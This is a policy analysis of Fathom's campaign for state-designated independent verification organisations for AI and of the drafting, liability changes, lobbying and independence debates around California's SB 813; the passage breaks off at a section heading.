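# Fathom's campaign for independent verification of AI in US state legislatures

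## What Fathom proposes and who stands behind it

Fathom is a San Francisco nonprofit that campaigns for governments to recognise private expert bodies that would check whether AI systems are safe. It went public on 23 July 2024, announcing $25 million in funding, its first polling results and an annual conference (Fathom, 2024). Since then it has worked mostly in state legislatures. A first bill, California's SB 813 of 2025, offered developers of certified systems protection from lawsuits. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 dropped that protection. It kept the private bodies but does not require developers to use them.

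Two co-founders run Fathom. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive, was chief of staff to Colorado's lieutenant governor and later led coalition work on technology at the firm Forbes Tate Partners, according to *A New Vision for Advancing AI Governance with Andrew Freedman* (2025), a podcast page from the Washington think tank CSIS. Bri Treece, the president, was previously chief operations officer of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, according to CSIS's *A Deep Dive Into IVOs with Fathom's Bri Treece*.

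The timing helps explain why they went to the states. In September 2024 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a hotly contested California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, and Congress had passed nothing comparable. State lawmakers had introduced hundreds of AI bills, but Freedman noted in a 2025 statement for Fathom that none centred on "private AI governance", his name for the idea at the time. He called federal legislation unrealistic and asked one or more states to go first.

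### How the scheme would work

Fathom has restated its scheme several times, and the details have moved. In its later form it runs like this:

1. A government, state or federal, sets the outcomes it wants, for instance on safety, privacy or security.
2. Private bodies apply to that government for designation, meaning formal recognition as a competent and independent verifier. Several can hold it at once and compete for clients.
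3. A developer that wants a check picks one of them. No developer has to.
4. The verifier works out technical criteria for the government's goals and tests the developer's system against them. A system that passes gets a certification, which the developer can show to customers and, depending on the statute, use in court.
5. The verifier can withdraw the certification if the developer stops complying, and the government can withdraw the verifier's designation.

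According to Fathom's 2026 article *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the arrangement is meant to keep the company that builds a system, the body that tests it and the authority that sets the standard separate.

Fathom's proposals have given certification less legal weight over time. In a 2025 statement, Freedman promised certified developers an affirmative defense, a fact that defeats a lawsuit if the defendant proves it, even if the plaintiff's other claims are true. It would have covered personal injury and property damage, and a developer would have lost it by acting recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. By the middle of 2025, Fathom's *The Solution to the Preemption vs Patchwork Debate* described protection against lawsuits as an option states could add to strengthen the incentive. A later page, Fathom's *Approach*, proposes a rebuttable presumption (a conclusion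 the court must start from, but which contrary evidence can overturn) or merely lets certification serve as supporting evidence. The remaining incentive is commercial, because Fathom expects buyers to prefer products with a trusted seal.

The state's role distinguishes Fathom's proposal from self-regulation, in which an industry body writes rules for its own members and answers mainly to them. The proposal also differs from direct government licensing, in which an agency would examine each AI system itself and could keep it off the market. Under Fathom's proposal, the state examines only the auditors, and a developer that doesn't use them can go on selling. The proposal most resembles an ordinary paid audit, in which a developer hires a firm, agrees on the scope with it, and gets a finding whose credibility depends on the firm's reputation. Designation adds a public judgement that the auditor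 is competent and a set of goals that the auditor did not choose. The developer still chooses the auditor, though, and much of the later dispute is about that choice.

Freedman's historical precedents blur these lines. In *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*, he cites the railway companies, which agreed on North American time zones in 1883, 35 years before the federal government wrote them into law, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, the community of engineers and vendors that maintains the internet's basic protocols. In both cases, an industry coordinated itself. No state licensed anyone to check the railways' clocks, and no state needed to, because a railway gains nothing by keeping a different time from its neighbours. An AI developer, however, can gain by skimping on safety. Fathom also cites Underwriters Laboratories, a company that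 tests and certifies consumer products such as smoke alarms, which is a much better match.

### Regulatory markets

Fathom's proposal derives from academic work that predates ChatGPT. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, outlined a global market in regulation in December 2019, when both were affiliated with OpenAI. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies such a market would regulate. Hadfield, now a professor at Johns Hopkins University, had already developed the general model in a 2017 book. The full version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), appeared in the journal *Jurimetrics*.

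Their argument starts from two shortages. Legislatures lack the technical capacity to turn broad aims into requirements for AI quickly enough. Industry has that capacity but lacks democratic authority, and a lot of what passes for technical standard-setting in AI is really a choice about values. Hadfield and Clark contrast steam boilers, which everyone agrees should not explode, with discrimination by an automated hiring tool, where people disagree about what counts as the harm. Engineers could settle the boiler question in private. On the second question, the International Organization for Standardization relies on committees of experts who mostly work for the companies that will adopt the standards, and then sells the results: Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them. (This is also a fair reply to Freedman's railways.)

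Under their proposal, government sets the outcome, as a number or a principle, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies must then hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete by being lax, because each has to meet the government's target to keep its licence.

Hadfield and Clark work through the example of the risk that someone uses a frontier model (one of the most capable general AI models) to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every developer of such models must have a contract with a licensed "red-teaming" company, a firm that attacks a model to find its weaknesses. A panel of experts would judge licence applicants against a general principle, roughly that their testing justifies high confidence that state-of-the-art attacks will not get the model to help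 non-state actors make listed toxins. At first the panel would decide case by case what "high confidence" means, and over time it would add specific measures. For this to work, the government must be able to tell good testing from bad, and the threat to revoke a licence must be credible. Hadfield and Clark accept that both conditions are necessary, and both are hard to meet. By then, 33 experts had already met, in April 2024, to work out how to put this regulatory model into operation, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*

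Fathom dropped compulsion from the regulatory markets model. Freedman accurately describes regulatory markets as a system in which governments require developers to obtain regulatory services, but then proposes bodies whose certification developers "could opt into". Dean Ball, an AI policy researcher whom Fathom took on in January 2025 for its new fellows programme (The Manila Times, 2025), defends the voluntary version more fully. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) names Hadfield and Clark's paper as one of his largest sources, thanks Freedman and Treece, and states that the views are his alone.

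Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license private bodies to publish safety and security standards and audit each participating developer once a year. In return, the developer would get a safe harbor, meaning immunity from tort suits (civil claims for injury or loss) over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. Ball argues that AI is becoming a platform like the telephone network or the electricity grid, and that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He wants the scheme to run alongside ordinary liability law so that firms can compare the two and choose, which he calls a kind of market test. This would show which system suits developers, but not whether fewer people get hurt. For that, Ball suggests that lawmakers could set targets, such as a number of incidents, once data exist.

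A voluntary market gives developers a reason to choose the most lenient verifier. Ball's solution is that if the commission revokes a private body's licence for negligence, every developer under that body loses its immunity, including those that did nothing wrong. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid a lax verifier. Ball concedes that this penalty is blunt and expects the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct. But the commission may be reluctant to use it even then. There are only a few frontier developers, so one revocation could suddenly expose a large part of the industry to lawsuits, which gives the commission a strong reason to overlook negligence.

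Fathom's 2025 proposal follows Ball's closely, but the state attorney general replaces the commission. The legal benefit also differs, covering injury and property damage generally, while Ball's covers only misuse by others. However, it is a defence that has to be proved in court, so it is probably weaker than outright immunity. Freedman gives two reasons for building on tort law. The first is that every state has it, so a standard of care defined in one state tends to influence the others. The second is that it already deals with physical harm and property damage, which he counts among the most significant near-term worries about AI.

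Hadfield and Clark's version requires companies to have their AI checked, which gives verifiers their customers. The checks are voluntary in Ball's version and in Fathom's first version, so legal protection has to attract companies. A statute with neither a requirement nor legal protection, like the one California ended up with, relies on the value of the seal to attract them.

### From MRO to IVO

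In the spring of 2025 Fathom called its private bodies multistakeholder regulatory organizations, or MROs. By July a new name, "independent verification organizations", was in use in *A New AI Regulatory Regime?*, a podcast about SB 813 (Frazier, Wagner and Freedman, 2025). Fathom's mid-2025 article uses the new name without mentioning the old one, so the reason for the switch has to be inferred.

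The proposal also changed in substance when the MRO became the IVO. The MRO was primarily a standards-setting body. It would develop best practices and certify companies against them, and its members would include industry leaders, independent experts and civil society. The IVO only translates goals set by government into tests, and Fathom describes its members as experts independent of both industry and government. This brings the idea closer to Hadfield and Clark's and answers the complaint that private bodies would be writing public policy. Fathom's early polling is decent evidence for the MRO but rather weaker evidence for the IVO, because it asked about a coalition that included AI companies. Freedman reports that 65% of voters would trust a coalition of AI companies, scholars and policy experts to develop guardrails, against 50% for the companies alone and 45% for the federal government.

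### Money and lobbying

Cause IQ's *Fathom Ai*, a database entry based on the nonprofit's tax return, lists 2024 revenue of $12,128,490, nearly all of it contributions, and expenses of $5,832,833. The $25 million in the launch announcement was set aside for the whole effort, while the return covers one year, so the figures need not conflict. Fathom reported no employees for 2024, but two years later its website listed sixteen staff. *Fathom Staff More Than Doubles*, an October 2025 release, introduces a former adviser to Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Jake Swanton, the head of state policy, who had held leadership roles in government affairs and advocacy at organisations including Lyft.

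Fathom also makes grants, which in 2024 included $1 million to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace for its AI programme, $300,000 to the Aspen Institute, and $67,500 to sponsor a dinner for entertainment industry leaders. Kindora's *Fathom AI Inc*, another nonprofit database, also lists Harvard Kennedy School and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, as recipients. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) names Fathom among the funders of AVERI, an institute that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Fathom lists AVERI as a partner.

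Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it accepts nothing from corporations, including AI companies. It does not name the philanthropists in that statement, and US law lets a charity of this type withhold donors' names from the public copy of its tax return. So even if Fathom takes no corporate money, outsiders may not know whether any of its donors made their fortunes in AI.

A separate body, Meridian Governance, Inc., handles the lobbying. The return describes it as a 501(c)(6), a tax category for business leagues and trade associations, which can lobby without the limits that apply to charities. Fathom's donation policy refers to Fathom, the charity, and does not specify whether Meridian follows the same rule. According to the return, no lobbying took place in 2024, the year before SB 813. Congress.wiki lists $20,000 of later federal lobbying on AI policy, through a firm called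 the Aquia Group, for a client named Fathom. It describes that client as a California technology company, so this is probably, but not certainly, the same organisation. Fathom has campaigned mostly in state capitols, so its spending there would be more informative, but its account of its work gives no figure.

### Allies, and which of them hold a title

On 21 April 2025, Fathom published an open letter to California's lawmakers supporting SB 813. The letter, in Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025), calls the bill the "most responsive, well-designed model yet" and stresses that its system is entirely voluntary. The 21 signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known computer scientists who have warned about AI, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig. Hadfield also signed, although her own model makes regulation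 compulsory.

Eight of the 21 are now among the eighteen "affiliate members" listed on Fathom's staff page: Hadfield, Bengio, Gregory Allen of CSIS, Andrew Hickl, Craig Watkins, Steve Omohundro, Kay Firth-Butterfield and the philosopher Peter Railton. The other affiliates include Ball and Michèle Flournoy, who runs the consultancy WestExec Advisors. The page does not show whether affiliates are paid or when they joined, so some of the eight may have joined after signing. Hinton, Russell and Lessig are not listed, and their signatures are the easiest to count as outside support.

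The ties go a little beyond formal titles. Allen interviewed Freedman about SB 813 on the CSIS podcast five days before the letter came out. Ball and Zach Graves, both affiliates, and Samuel Hammond, a signer, work at the Foundation for American Innovation, which has received a grant from Fathom. None of this suggests that Fathom bought anyone's opinion. Hadfield had argued for private regulators for years before Fathom existed, and it seems more likely that Fathom brought together people who already agreed with it. But the scholars, the think tanks and Fathom overlap, so a legislator who treats them as separate voices will count some of them twice.

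The overlap now extends to Governor Newsom's advisers. In September 2026 he chose four experts, including Hadfield, to advise on an executive order about independent oversight of AI companies. Newsroom America's *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) identifies her by her posts at Johns Hopkins and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. On 29 October Fathom (2026) announced an Executive Council of former governors, national security leaders and AI experts from both parties, which adds political figures to the campaign's academic supporters.

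## Liability protection in California's SB 813

On 26 March 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, replaced the text of his bill SB 813, which had been about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, with Fathom's proposal. Fathom was the bill's sponsor, which in California means the outside group that brings a legislator the idea and campaigns for it. The bill changed a good deal over the next seventeen months, above all in what a developer would gain in court from having its system checked. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the bill's successive texts and votes.

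### Negligence and the fleet example

Under California's Civil Code, people are liable for injuries they cause on purpose or through a lack of ordinary care. To win a negligence suit, the injured person has to prove that the defendant had a duty to take care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused the injury. A company that took every reasonable precaution wins such a suit, even if its product hurt someone. It is hard to say what counts as reasonable care in developing AI, because courts have had little chance to decide.

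*SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis for a hearing on 29 April, applies the bill to a hypothetical case. A company buys certified self-driving software for its fleet and notices serious safety problems with it, but puts the vehicles on public streets anyway, and a pedestrian dies.

Without SB 813, the pedestrian's family could sue both companies. Its case against the fleet operator would be strong, because the operator knew about the danger and ignored it. The case against the developer would be harder, because the family would have to show that the developer was careless too, for instance that it skipped tests that would have found the fault.

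### From a complete defence to a piece of evidence

The March 2025 text gave anyone sued over a certified system, not only its developer, an affirmative defense against claims for injury or property damage. The defendant had to prove only that an MRO had certified the model or application and that the certification was in force when the injury happened. The bill made an exception for claims of intentional misconduct but lacked Freedman's exceptions for recklessness and gross negligence.

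In the staff's example, the family therefore gets nothing from either company. The developer and the fleet operator both cite the certification in their defense. The operator's conduct was reckless, but the staff read it as falling short of intentional misconduct. The MRO might lose its designation. The staff thought the only defendant left might be the attorney general, who had designated the MRO. They also saw a perverse incentive for companies using certified software not to look for faults, because nobody could then show that they meant to cause harm.

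McNerney agreed to amendments, and the committee passed the bill 10–0. The new text replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had exercised reasonable care. The presumption covered only developers, and admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it would overcome it, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

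Under that version, the fleet operator loses its protection, and the family can sue it for ordinary negligence. The family's case against the developer requires evidence of carelessness, such as poor test records or unanswered complaints.

The family would have had to do almost the same thing anyway. A person suing for negligence already has to prove it, so a presumption of care that contrary evidence can remove adds little. It might matter in the unusual cases where the law lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself. As worded, it would not have helped against a claim of strict product liability, where the maker of a defective product is liable however careful it was. The March defence would have stopped those claims too. The protection therefore probably lost most of its legal value in April 2025, about five weeks after the bill appeared, although a certification might still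 have impressed a jury.

The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on 23 May 2025, which stopped it for the year. McNerney brought it back on 5 January 2026 with a new text that gave the attorney general's role to a state AI commission and changed MROs to IVOs. The amendments removed the presumption without replacing it. The Senate passed this version 31–7 on 27 January. The deletion is easy to miss because the floor analysis, the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), repeats a 2025 cost estimate that still describes the presumption. Under the January text, the family could sue both companies under ordinary negligence law. Either company could offer the certification as evidence, and the court would decide how much weight to give it.

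Provisions on liability returned to the bill in the Assembly. A June 2026 amendment provided that failing to meet a standard would not by itself make anyone liable. At the 1 July hearing, McNerney accepted another amendment, which made the fact that a system had been audited "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from that system. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) attributes the change to stakeholder feedback. Both provisions, with small changes, are now in section 8898.4 of the Government Code.

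Under the enacted law, the family can again sue both companies and must prove that each was negligent. Either defendant can cite an audit, since the provision covers the use of AI as well as its development. An audit would do little for the fleet operator, because it had seen the faults itself. It might help the developer more, but the family can reply that the audit was out of date or looked at the wrong things. An audit could even help the family if it found faults that the developer then did not fix.

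It's not obvious which audits qualify. The final text, printed in full in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), refers to a standard "identified under this chapter". The July version would have had the commission write safety standards, but the enacted version only requires the Government Operations Agency to identify and consider existing standards while it draws up criteria for verifiers. It's unclear whether a developer could rely on all of those standards in court. It's also unclear whether an IVO's main work would count as an audit. The only audit the law defines is a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, whereas an IVO's distinctive expertise is in assessing the risks of the model itself. The enacted text does not mention certification.

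### The argument over a shield

The 2025 versions of SB 813 open with findings that make a case for legal protection, starting from the premise that developers need an incentive to seek voluntary verification. Testing costs money and may reveal problems, so a developer with nothing to gain won't volunteer. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff replied that the trust of customers and government buyers might be incentive enough.

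A coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), the Children's Advocacy Institute and TechEquity went further. It wanted lawmakers to require regulation, as they do for other products that can cause substantial harm. A requirement would remove the problem of incentives, but for a voluntary scheme the premise is fairly sound. It got unexpected support in January 2026 from TechNet, a technology trade association that opposed the bill throughout. TechNet complained that the bill, which by then no longer included the presumption, "lacks clear incentives".

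The findings also stated, without offering evidence, that reducing the risk of litigation encourages investment and innovation. A group of academics and other experts supporting the bill similarly wrote that widespread adoption depends on trust and on "legal and regulatory clarity". The committee's staff countered that the risk of a lawsuit makes companies take precautions, so a certified developer would have little financial reason to do more than the certification required. They wrote that SB 813 set a ceiling for safety, unlike the vetoed SB 1047, which would have set a floor.

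The industry's behaviour also counts against this premise. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress all opposed SB 813 in April 2025, while it still contained the full defence. The Chamber of Commerce complained of vague terms such as "heightened care" and doubted that the attorney general had the technical expertise to choose the MROs. It and TechNet also objected that MROs would leave out industry's views. These complaints may be fair, but if fear of lawsuits were seriously holding AI back, one would expect companies to accept some vagueness in return for what the staff called "near total immunity".

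The most important premise is that certification shows due care. An MRO was supposed to verify heightened care, which is more than negligence law requires. If it did that reliably, a certified developer would almost never be negligent, and victims would lose only claims that should fail anyway.

The staff doubted that any certification could anticipate the risks of a system that works in open-ended settings and keeps changing. They also found the state's control over the MROs weak. The attorney general could not modify an applicant's plan, and the bill set no minimum standard for an MRO's independence from the industry. The CITED coalition illustrated the problem with a hypothetical armed AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. The drone's developer would escape liability even if the attorney general were already taking action against the MRO, or the MRO against the developer,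 because liability depended only on whether the certification was still in force on the day of the crash.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people and so have a professional interest in keeping lawsuits available, argue that the defence serves no useful purpose. They say that a company that follows good MRO standards can already argue in court that it met its duty of care by doing so, and that an injured person should not lose a claim because of poor standards.

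This argument is strong but incomplete, because a company that would eventually win still has to pay its lawyers and can't be sure that a jury won't judge it with hindsight. A full defence ends such cases early. It changes the final result only where a jury would have found a certified company careless, so the disagreement is about whether juries or certifiers would more often be right. In 2025 California had no MROs and no MRO standards, so lawmakers would have had to trust the certifiers without a track record to judge them by.

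McNerney's published statement barely addresses any of this. He called the bill "innovative and pragmatic" and promised standards from independent experts without "endless red tape". His substantive response was to accept the weaker presumption. In arguing for the January 2026 version, Fathom still credited the bill with "legal risk mitigation", although the text no longer mentioned liability. Fathom compared IVOs with the body that sets American accounting standards, with federal cybersecurity frameworks and with LEED, a label for green buildings. The LEED comparison is revealing because the label's appeal is mostly that tenants and buyers value it. In its later letter on the Assembly version, Fathom argued that verification would give careful companies a market advantage, which is close to what the committee's staff had suggested in April 2025.

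### Supporters, opponents and the missing explanation

The legislature's analyses list who had registered a position at each stage.

| Date | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (affirmative defense) | Fathom; 21 individuals | California Chamber of Commerce; Chamber of Progress; TechNet; Consumer Attorneys of California; CITED; Children's Advocacy Institute; Tech Equity Action |
| January 2026 (no liability provision) | Fathom; 21 individuals | The same seven; Abundance Institute; Electronic Frontier Foundation |
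| July 2026 (audit as evidence, proposed) | Fathom; Meridian Governance; Omidyar Network; Little Hoover Commission; Oakland Privacy; Children Now; Mothers Against Media Addiction; Alliance for Secure AI; Transparency Coalition; Eticas; four academics. If amended: Encode; Secure AI Project | TechNet; Valley Industry and Commerce Association. Unless amended: California Chamber of Commerce |
| 30 August 2026 (audit as evidence, final text) | Anthropic; Encode; Fathom | Business Software Alliance |

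The entries for January 2026 are probably out of date, since the same analysis carried over an old cost estimate. By July the consumer groups were no longer listed as opponents. The liability shield may therefore have been their main objection, but their absence from the list doesn't mean they support the bill, and the CITED coalition had also objected to giving regulatory power to private bodies. The July list of supporters makes Fathom's backing look slightly broader than it is, because Meridian Governance is Fathom's lobbying arm.

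Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the final list, which did not include OpenAI. Anthropic argued that qualified outsiders should "check the homework" of developers and presented the law as a step towards requiring such checks. It did not mention protection from lawsuits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, said a single-state framework was premature and the safeguards on verifiers' competence were too weak. It also feared that plaintiffs would use section 8898.4, which had begun seventeen months earlier as protection for defendants. If an audit counts as evidence, a company without one may look careless, and courts could come to expect audits that are meant to be voluntary. The law rules out liability "solely" for failing to meet a standard, which only partly addresses this concern.

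Neither the Senate's floor analysis of January 2026 nor the Assembly committee's analysis in July gives a reason for dropping the presumption. Cost is a plausible one. In May 2025, the California Senate Appropriations Committee's staff identified two expenses: the attorney general's work designating MROs, and extra court time because of the presumption, at roughly $10,500 in staff costs per eight-hour day. The January amendments removed both.

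But appropriations committees also stop bills for political reasons, and the consumer groups had urged McNerney to remove the shield. Fathom was treating legal protection as optional by mid-2025 and may not have fought hard to keep it.

### The final votes and what the law requires

The Assembly passed the final text 67–6 on 30 August 2026, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 37–0 the same day. (LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) gives 37–0 in the bill's history but 39–0 in the roll call, possibly because senators added their votes afterwards.) None of the seven senators who had voted no in January voted no again. Newsom signed the bill on 9 September. McNerney's office and Fathom call it the first state framework of its kind, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

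Most of the duties in the law fall on the Government Operations Agency. The commission disappeared in the August amendments, after the Assembly's appropriations staff had estimated that the whole scheme would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. By 1 January 2028 the agency must:

- set out what an applicant for IVO designation has to submit, including the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use;
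- write criteria for choosing IVOs, covering technical expertise and independence from the company under assessment (an IVO may take that company's money, but not on terms that depend on the result);
- write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, for example over conflicts of interest or lapses in cybersecurity;
- publish its requirements and criteria, with a notice that the state is not endorsing any AI system.

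The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report their findings to the legislature. Each IVO must report annually on its standards, its methods, and any funding changes that bear on its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security-related information if it describes what it removed and why.

No developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California. An IVO does not have to check whether a system complies with state law. The law sets no deadline for the agency to designate the first IVO. It also does not set safety outcomes, which is the first step in Fathom's own scheme. Each applicant proposes its own measures, and the agency judges whether the applicant is competent to use them.

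## Whether paid private verifiers can be independent

Under California's law, the developer chooses and pays its verifier and decides what the verifier examines. This leaves the model open to the criticism that it is light-touch self-regulation. In 2025 the CITED coalition said that SB 813 would privatise the state's regulatory authority, and the staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that it outsourced government's oversight role.

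Strictly speaking, the label is wrong, because the state decides who may act as an IVO. But a state-designated verifier can still be afraid of losing a client. It may depend on the company it assesses, on another funder such as a donor or that company's rival, or on the state body that designates it. Successive versions of SB 813 treated these dependencies differently.

### What the versions of SB 813 secured

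| Independence from | March 2025 text | April 2025 amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company assessed | Attorney general weighs independence from the AI industry; verifier audits its own independence yearly | Attorney general must write conflict-of-interest rules | Agency considers whether the verifier is free of the company's control and has no operational or management dependence on it |
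| Whoever pays | Yearly self-audit covers funding sources | Rules must cover reporting on donors and on certification income | Verifier may charge market rates but may not accept fees that depend on the result; it reports relevant funding changes |
| The designating body | Attorney general cannot modify a verifier's plan but can revoke its designation on listed grounds; designation lasts three years | Attorney general sets baseline requirements for plans | Agency writes the procedures for suspending or ending a designation; no fixed term |

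The 2025 versions required independence from the AI industry. The enacted text, as GovBuddy prints it, requires independence from "the party being assessed" and its affiliates. A verifier whose entire income comes from AI companies' fees can therefore qualify. A verifier owned by a rival developer can perhaps qualify too, although the agency could object under a more general clause on conflicts of interest.

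The older standard was broader but weak, because it set no threshold and the MRO would have audited itself. The April 2025 amendments made the strongest promises about donors.

The enacted law directs the agency to "consider" whether an applicant meets the independence criteria, which is weaker than requiring it to reject applicants that don't. The ban on result-based fees is firmer, because an IVO "shall not" accept them.

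Independence from the state is harder to judge, because it conflicts with accountability to the state. The March 2025 text protected verifiers well, because the attorney general could not change their plans and had to designate at least one of them. The CITED coalition read the bill as requiring this even if no applicant was good enough. The Government Operations Agency has more discretion. Its procedures must cover any conduct that reasonably calls a verifier's integrity, objectivity or competence into question, and the law has no provision for appeals. A governor's administration could in principle use that power to punish an inconvenient finding. Pressure from clients seems the larger danger, though, because they provide the verifiers' income.

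### The race to the bottom

The committee's staff warned in 2025 that private certification could start a race to the bottom. They argued that standards would fall if verifiers competed for clients, clients preferred lenient verifiers, and the state lacked the expertise to notice when a verifier became too lenient.

Fathom accepts the first premise, since its design includes competition between verifiers. It told the committee that only a handful of bodies were likely to qualify, so competition might be mild at first. The number of clients also matters, because a verifier that specialises in the few frontier developers would lose a large share of its income if one left. A verifier of hiring tools would have many more possible clients, so it would risk less by annoying one.

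On the second premise, Fathom replies that developers opt in to earn a "trusted signal". A seal from a verifier that passes everyone signals nothing, so a developer that wants to be believed should pay for a strict one. This is a decent answer if buyers can tell strict verifiers from lax ones. A bank with its own technical staff might be able to, but a parent choosing a chatbot for a child probably can't. The answer also got stronger when SB 813 lost its liability shield. Under the March 2025 text, a certificate from the laxest MRO protected a developer in court as much as one from the strictest, but now a court can give a weak audit little weight.

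The ban on result-based fees doesn't remove the incentive to please clients, because a client that pays a flat fee may still hire another IVO next year if it dislikes the findings.

The third premise raises the hardest question to answer. In 2025 the committee's staff doubted that the attorney general could keep monitoring the verifiers. News From The States reported in October 2026, in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, that lawmakers were still learning about the evaluators' job and its pitfalls. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) also asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she has a commercial interest in the answer.

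Experts would struggle as well. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but says that evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to measure are notoriously difficult to build. A lenient verifier can therefore choose a respectable-looking test that the system is likely to pass, without falsifying anything.

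Fathom replies that its model separates the builder, the tester and the standard-setter. If government sets a target, outsiders can at least ask whether a test measures progress towards it. But California sets no target, so the tester does much of the standard-setter's job, and the law doesn't create the separation that Fathom relies on.

The agency will also have little information about results. The March 2025 text let the attorney general revoke a designation if a system the MRO had certified caused significant harm, or if technology had made its methods obsolete. The harm test was crude because it could penalize a careful but unlucky verifier, but it required less technical expertise than judging the verifier's methods. The enacted law's grounds for revocation all concern the verifier's conduct: departures from appropriate standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records,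 doubtful integrity or competence, and cybersecurity lapses. The agency may add others when it writes the procedures.

The yearly reports have changed in a similar way. An MRO would have reported on its certifications, but an IVO doesn't have to disclose how many systems it approved or whether any later failed. The agency therefore might not find out if an IVO approved every system it reviewed.

Standards can also fail because they cover too little, even if no auditor is lenient. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites evidence that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. California lets the developer and its verifier decide the scope of an assessment, so they could agree on an equally narrow one and still carry it out honestly.

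### Fathom's own interest

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis describes Fathom, the bill's sponsor, as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO". Fathom counted itself among the few bodies with the necessary expertise. The CITED coalition wasn't sure that any organisation in the country could meet the qualifications, "other than perhaps the sponsor".

This was a serious conflict of interest. The liability shield would have made an MRO's certificate very valuable, and Fathom might have been one of the few bodies able to issue one. Fathom's nonprofit status limits what its founders could gain personally, but a nonprofit can still benefit from income and influence.

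Fathom now presents itself differently. In its 2026 statement on a federal bill, Fathom says it "developed and championed" the verification model. On the web page about its approach, it says it works with evaluation providers and with organisations on the demand side to build capacity. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a workshop it held in Paris in February 2026, where panels discussed the state of AI assurance and the incentives that might help the market grow. Fathom neither repeats nor renounces the 2025 ambition in these accounts.

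Fathom's staff page lists Graeme Finley as vice president of AI Assurance Provider Services and PJ Amelia as director of Member Services. These titles suggest that Fathom supports verifiers and has a membership scheme. The page doesn't explain what either service does, who uses it or whether anyone pays for it. If verifiers pay, Fathom would earn money from a market that its own legislation helps to create. That would be a milder conflict of interest than selling the certificates itself, but legislators should know about it.

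The enacted law would not stop Fathom from applying for designation. A nonprofit can qualify as an AI auditor if it conducts audits for others, and the law makes no exception for the bill's sponsor. Fathom could rule this out by publicly promising not to apply.

### The opposite complaint from industry

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce thought the MROs would be too far from industry. TechNet wanted California to use established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization and the American National Standards Institute, and noted that the state's Air Resources Board and Department of Motor Vehicles already used them. It feared that "overly academic" verifiers would focus on public disclosures and overlook what companies do internally, such as risk testing and safeguards for particular products.

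TechNet has a point about knowledge, because the engineers who built a system often know best where it breaks. But Hadfield and Clark pointed out that company employees dominate international standards committees, so TechNet's remedy is closer to self-regulation than Fathom's proposal is.

Industry got much of what it asked for in the enacted law. The agency gives company engineers seats on its working groups. It must also consider standards from established bodies and from AI companies, and align its criteria with existing audit standards where practicable. Companies that IVOs may one day assess will therefore help shape the criteria for choosing IVOs.

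The agency must also consider standards that AI auditors have written for themselves. One likely candidate is AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members assess AI systems. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's rules on conflicts of interest have many gaps. They don't cover an evaluator's recent employment, past consulting or pending job offers, and they let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

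Bak-Coleman invents a case in which a rich father invests in his daughter's AI company while his charity funds his son's evaluation organisation. During an evaluation, the daughter offers her brother a job at four times his salary. The case is a caricature that shows what the rules would permit, not what any evaluator has done. Bak-Coleman also objects that the standard can't deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access to the company.

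### METR at OpenAI

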